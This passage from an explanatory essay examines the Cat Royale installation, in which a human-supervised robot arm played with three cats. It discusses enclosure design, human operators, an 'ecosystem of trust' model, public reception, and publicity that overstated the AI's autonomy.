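The safety argument is sound for the studio as it was, but the team had built the enclosure themselves. A secure passage might have let the cats return to their living quarters without meeting any cables, although it would have required money and space. It could still have left the artists with an empty room, so the need to keep the show running probably influenced the decision more than one would think from the safety argument alone.

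Benford and colleagues admit that closing the door ruled out whatever the cats might have expressed by coming and going, and that the tension "to some extent, ultimately remained unresolved". They also present this tension as part of the work, because it could make the audience think about the wider implications of AI. That may be true, but it doesn't help a cat that wants to go out. The cats' habit of waiting at the door before sessions suggests that they were willing to enter, but doesn't show that they would have chosen to stay for three hours.

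### Designing the room as well as the robot

Schneiders and colleagues conclude that designers should plan the world around a robot as carefully as the robot itself. They borrow a scheme from the writer Stewart Brand, who divided a building into six layers that change at different speeds: site, structure, skin, services, space plan and stuff. Cat Royale's designers concentrated on the last three.

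The "stuff" was mainly toys. String and feathers moved in lively, unpredictable ways that would have been hard to program, and they drew the cats' attention away from the arm. The toys made collisions more likely but much softer. The space plan gave the cats places to watch from before they decided to join in, and gave the robot somewhere to keep its toys out of their reach. Services included power, cabling and hatches that let people reach in without letting the cats out.

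The incident with the boa supports the argument. The team could have tried to build a robot that detected the tubes and steered around them, but shortening a stick was quicker. Schneiders and colleagues give other examples, such as the hospital robot Moxi, whose makers put stickers on doors so that it could interact with them correctly. People who own robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers already rearrange their homes and gardens to suit them. Schneiders and colleagues find this encouraging because many people enjoy interior design and are good at it, but few can reprogram a robot. They also mention that hedgehogs have been injured by robotic lawnmowers, whose designers had not considered what else lives in a garden.

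Cat Royale is an extreme case, though. The artists started with an empty room and had a lot of freedom, while most homes are already full of furniture and their occupants use the space for other things. The authors accept that the installation is too large, expensive and labour-intensive to copy directly in a home. They also tried only one room, so they cannot say which of its features mattered most, or how well the same robot would have done in an ordinary living room.

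### Keeping people involved

Schneiders and colleagues also conclude that designers should support the people around a robot and make their part more rewarding, instead of trying to remove them. They acknowledge that Cat Royale may have needed so many people only because it was a prototype, and that better software could eventually take over the operator's job and the scoring. But they prefer to treat people, like the cats, as a vital part of the system.

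The researchers give practical and personal reasons for keeping people involved when robots play with cats. Someone has to take responsibility for the animals and put things right when they go wrong. Cats will not respect a robot's limits or tidy up after a game, and in 2024 the researchers thought robots were nowhere near able to do all the untangling and repair themselves. People also choose to care for their pets, and a robot that did all the playing might weaken the bond between cat and owner. The researchers suggest that the robot supply slow, patient movements while the owner judges the cat's mood and improvises. Owners who were out could later watch recordings and rate the games to help train the robot.

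The practical argument depends partly on how good the technology is. Better robots may need less help with tangled string, and a program could keep count of treats. But an owner would still be responsible for an injured cat, however capable the robot became. The argument about relationships does not depend on the technology, but Cat Royale did not test it. The people operating the robot were artists and researchers, and nobody measured whether taking part brought Ed closer to his cats.

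An owner who has to hold down a button throughout every game might also find it easier to pick up the string and play with the cat directly. Shared control would make more sense for someone who has difficulty doing that. Some people with severe disabilities wrote in online comments that an arm like this might let them keep a pet they could not otherwise look after.

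## Trust: what made the robot trustworthy and how the public responded

In their 2025 paper on the ecosystem of trust, Benford and colleagues use a common definition of trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the other party that justify this willingness.

Too much trust in a robot can lead to misuse, and too little can lead to disuse, where people don't use a machine that could have helped them. An owner who trusts a robot too much might, for example, go away for the weekend and leave a kitten with one that cannot untangle its own string. Making the public more trusting is therefore good only if the robots are trustworthy.

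Before the event, Benford set a slightly higher standard on Blast Theory's project page, describing trustworthy systems as "worthy of us placing trust in them to act in our best interests". The play ratings were a poor guide to a cat's best interests, so people had to judge what those interests were.

### Who was trusting whom

The cats were most at risk, but they couldn't tell anyone how they felt about the robot, so the team relied on the welfare officer to judge whether they appeared to trust it. A cat that crouches within reach of the arm is vulnerable, but it may just want the feather, or may not see the arm as a danger. It is hard to say that an animal is willing to take a risk it doesn't know about.

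Benford and colleagues also ask whether the team could trust the cats not to damage the robot. Clover's fight for the orange bird suggests that the team could not trust them completely.

Ed, the cats' owner, had more at stake than any other person. According to Blast Theory, he had been part of the development process since meeting the artists the year before. This gave him time to get to know the people in charge as well as the machine. The artists also limited what he had to trust the machine with. They promised that the AI would not be responsible for any of the cats' welfare needs, and that the welfare officer would control food, water, warmth and light. The robot provided only games and the occasional treat.

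The artists trusted the decision engine to suggest games, but not to make the final choice. The university trusted the artists with its reputation. The audience had nothing of their own at risk, because the robot could not reach them or their pets. By the definition above, they could form an opinion about whether to trust a robot, but could not trust this one. They did, however, have to trust Blast Theory's word that the cats were well.

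Benford and colleagues wanted to study trust outside the laboratory. They cite Salem and colleagues' 2015 point that volunteers may feel safe just because they are in a lab, and that ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment that involves real danger. Cat Royale involved real animals and a robot that sometimes went wrong. But Ed also had good reasons to feel safe, since an operator was ready to stop the robot and a specialist was watching his cats. His willingness to take part shows that he trusted the whole arrangement, but it is weak evidence that he would have left the cats alone with the arm.

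### Five layers around the robot

The ecosystem paper is an attempt to describe that whole arrangement. Pepita Barnard, one of its authors, presented it in Naples on 11 September 2025 at the International Conference on Social Robotics + AI, as Barnard, in *Presenting Cat Royale*, recounts. The authors adapted an "onion" model by John Wilson and Sarah Sharples, which puts people and technology at the centre and the wider working environment on the outside. They first sorted everyone involved in Cat Royale into five layers, and then gave each layer a general name that could apply to other robots:

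| Layer | In Cat Royale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal workspace | The enclosure | The toys had to be safe to bite, with no sharp or toxic parts |
| Orchestration | The control room | The operator judged when to release a toy that a cat was pulling |
| Wider workspace | The artists' studio | Locked doors kept the cats in and strangers out |
| Organisational culture | Developers, advisers and ethics committees | Vets and the RSPCA advised on monitoring the cats |
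| Public sphere | Audiences, press and social media | The touring film asked viewers whether they would trust the robot |

Most research on trust in robots concerns the innermost layer, for example how a robot's size, personality, facial expressions and small talk affect people's trust in it. Benford and colleagues do not dispute the findings, but think they cover only a small part of what a robot needs to be trustworthy outside a lab.

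In the studio, both the cats and the staff had somewhere to relax away from the robot and the cameras. A "toy wrangler" maintained the robot's attachments. A loose toy or a tired operator could have caused an accident even if the robot had followed its program exactly.

The outermost layer includes people who never chose to deal with a robot, such as pedestrians who meet a delivery robot on the pavement. Benford and colleagues think the public may be the long-term judge of whether robots are trustworthy.

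### How far the map can be trusted

The map is a useful checklist. A hospital buying a care robot, for example, might think to ask who would operate it at night, where staff would take breaks and whom a patient's family could complain to. The paper, by its own account, does not offer a solution or a "cook book" that others can apply directly to another setting.

The team also did not measure trust. The paper has no ratings from Ed, the operators, the ethics committees or the audience, so it cannot show that any layer made anyone more trusting or the robot more trustworthy. Some safeguards, such as the operator's switch, were probably essential, while others may have added little. Because the team used all of them at once, as any responsible team would have, nobody could tell which ones mattered.

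People who worked on the project drew the map, although they discussed it with others. The University of Nottingham's *Workshop report 2 Cat Royale* describes a workshop, led by the philosopher Lydia Farina, on whether the project's "ecosystem" was compatible with priorities and policies for responsible AI. Benford, Tandavanitj, Chamberlain and Schneiders, who had all worked on Cat Royale, took part. An independent account might have given more space to conflicts between the layers. For instance, the artists' wish for a lively show came from the public sphere but affected which games the cats were offered in the enclosure.

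A more serious problem is that the map mixes things that make a robot trustworthy with things that make people trust it. An arm too weak to hurt a cat makes the robot more trustworthy, while a press agency mainly affects whether people trust it, because a good press release makes the robot no safer. Benford and colleagues call a carefully planned communications strategy essential for building trust and dealing with problems. This is reasonable if the strategy describes the robot accurately, but one that exaggerated the robot's abilities would encourage misuse.

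### The backlash that the university feared

The team had prepared carefully for a hostile reaction. In their paper on the ethical review, Benford and colleagues recall that many people found the idea of cats living with a robot in a "utopia" intriguing but also somewhat uncomfortable. The university's animal welfare body warned of damage to the university's reputation. The computer science ethics committee thought the media or protest groups might move on from the welfare of three cats to "AI being forced onto animals without their consent (and humans are next)". It also asked the team to consider whether the project's framing might provoke such a response.

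The team had already tightened its communications plan after the animal welfare body's warning. The artists and the principal investigator would speak to the media, while the other researchers would stay anonymous at least during filming and the first public events. The team prepared answers to likely questions, took media training and briefed the university's press office. A press agency helped write a crisis plan in case a cat was injured or the project faced a social media backlash. The studio doors had locks partly in case opponents of the project turned up in person.

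Some social scientists object to ethics committees considering reputation at all. Benford and colleagues cite concerns that universities use ethical review to avoid embarrassment and to weed out politically sensitive studies. They do not accuse their own committees of this, and they describe the process as constructive. The concern about reputation was useful here because it pushed the team to state more clearly how it would treat the cats. But a university worried about its image might prefer that nobody heard about a minor accident, even if knowing about it would help the public decide whether to trust robots.

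When the team wrote the ethics paper, galleries and festivals had shown the film three times, the national press had covered it, and the artists had answered many questions, but the team had seen "nothing to suggest an outcry or backlash". They were well placed to notice a large protest, so this is good evidence that there wasn't one. It is weaker evidence that people approved, because viewers who felt uneasy may have said nothing, and the team does not describe any systematic count of comments or articles.

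It is also unclear whether the communications plan deserves the credit. The cats came to no harm, so the team never found out how the public would have reacted to an injury.

### Where people saw Cat Royale

The video installation had appeared in five cities by July 2025, according to Adams and colleagues:

| Venue | Dates |
|---|---|
| World Science Festival, Brisbane | March to April 2023 |
| Science Gallery London | June 2023 to January 2024 |
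| Wales Millennium Centre, Cardiff | January to February 2024 |
| Museum of Contemporary Art, Taipei | January to May 2024 |
| Teatr Studio, Warsaw | 2024 |

After Brisbane, the venues showed the edited film, which ran for seven or eight hours (published accounts differ). The team also posted a three-to-five-minute highlights video on social media for each of the twelve days.

Blast Theory puts the Brisbane audience at more than 400,000 people but does not explain where the figure comes from. The screens were in Queen Street Mall, a busy pedestrian shopping street, so it may include many people who only glanced at them while passing. Adams and colleagues say more cautiously that "hundreds of thousands" have experienced the work, counting both the tour and social media. Either way, Cat Royale reached far more people than most research on robots does, though the figures do not show how many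 stayed long enough to think about trust.

The work won a 2024 Webby People's Voice Award, an internet prize that the public decides by voting online. Schneiders's web page about the project also lists a 2025 "Digital Dozen" award from Columbia University's Digital Storytelling Lab and two nominations for the AI & Robotics Award 2025. At the CHI conference in 2024, the paper on designing the robot's world won a best paper award, and the paper on ethical review received an honourable mention. These are good signs that people enjoyed the work and that other researchers valued it, but none of the awards was for changing anyone's view of robots.

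### Asking the audience

The project used several questionnaires to find out what viewers thought. Blast Theory's page linked to one for people who had visited the Brisbane installation. An earlier version of the page, *Welcome to Cat Royale*, invited everyone else to take a short audience survey. Science Gallery London offered visitors a third questionnaire, about using AI for care in the home.

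Kate Devlin of King's College London designed the gallery survey. She said beforehand that she wanted to ask visitors about their attitudes to automated care and how much they accepted and trusted the technology. People often propose robots to solve the shortage of care workers, she wrote, but suggesting that machines "look after our Granny" is quite different from seeing it happen. She thought Britain's devotion to its pets might make the question easier to explore.

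In July 2025, Adams and colleagues described a systematic analysis of the audience's response as "ongoing". A year later, Schneiders, Benford, Devlin, Chamberlain and Fischer published *Provoking Public Reflection on Robotics and AI through Cat Royale, an Artistic Installation* in the *Proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Creativity and Cognition*. Devlin is a co-author, so her London survey may well have supplied some of its evidence.

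Benford and colleagues presented the paper in London that month. In a notice about the conference, Somabotics (2026), a research project at Nottingham, said the presentation would show how the work encourages viewers to think about the ethics of robots and AI and their effects on society. The notice gives no results. Encouraging reflection is also a fairly modest aim, and the artists might consider it met even if visitors left as wary of care robots as before.

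Measuring a change in trust would be harder. Visitors to an exhibition about AI and care have already shown an interest in the subject, and those who fill in a survey are probably more interested still. If they answer only after seeing the film, researchers cannot tell whether it changed their minds. Researchers would need to survey the same people beforehand, or compare them with similar people who had not seen the film.

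Benford and colleagues cite research suggesting that trust in a social robot develops in phases, over repeated encounters. Ed spent seventeen days in the studio with his cats, while someone in Queen Street Mall might have watched for two minutes. A survey can record both people's opinions, but only Ed had much chance to develop this kind of trust.

### What the public heard about the people in charge

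Viewers also needed to know what they were judging, but the team had designed the robot to appear to handle the cats on its own. The project's publicity did not always correct that impression.

Blast Theory's page opens by describing a robot arm "controlled by an AI", which had the arm offer a game every few minutes and learned which games each cat liked best. The questions and answers that follow give a more accurate account, in which a person approved each game, scored the cats' response and held down a safety switch. According to these answers, the welfare officer would use the Cat Stress Score to set each cat's happiness percentage at the start of the day, which the play ratings would then change. If the team kept to this plan, the percentage shown on screen started each day as a specialist's judgement.

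*Are cats and AI the puurrrrfect partnership?*, a University of Nottingham press release from June 2023, opens by reporting that the cats "liked it", according to initial observations. It then says that the robot used AI to learn which games they most enjoyed. Both claims are stronger than the later research papers support.

Steer (2023) opened *Moving Beyond Killer Robots*, a review of the London exhibition for Artnet News, by asking whether readers would let a robot wash them. Blast Theory hoped its audience would take this step from cats to people, but it is a big one, because a person being washed cannot retreat to a high perch as the cats could.

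When the University of Nottingham publicised the two CHI papers in May 2024, its press release acknowledged the people behind the robot, quoting Schneiders on "the various roles of the humans-in-the-loop". Earth.com repeated his remarks in *Would you trust a robot to look after your cat?* and said that people were needed for animal welfare and for recovering from breakdowns. This account was more accurate than the early publicity, but the article followed the press release so closely that it is weak evidence of what the public or independent critics thought.

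Benford also told the pet website Kinship that domestic robot arms were still some way off, and that people would need to redesign their homes to accommodate them. This fits what the team learned from building the enclosure. Kinship's *Can AI Raise a Cat?* describes that enclosure as "supported largely by artificial intelligence", which overstates the software's role. The article also says the researchers discovered that there is still no replacement for the human touch. Cat Royale did show that this robot needed people to keep it working, but it did not show that a person would have played with the cats any better.

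Leaving people out of the story could affect how much viewers trust the next robot. Benford and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Stower and colleagues found that people can give high trust ratings to a robot that takes risks, provided it also performs well. Cat Royale's robot seemed to perform well partly because an operator untangled its toys and an artist turned down unsuitable games. Someone who saw only the film might reasonably conclude that a similar robot arm could be left alone with a cat.

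Researchers could test this by showing the same clip to two groups and telling only one of them about the operator, the artist and the welfare officer. If the informed group were less willing to leave a cat with the robot, the film alone would be encouraging too much trust. The informed group might instead be more willing, if it reassured them that people were watching. In that case, they would be trusting the people as much as the robot.
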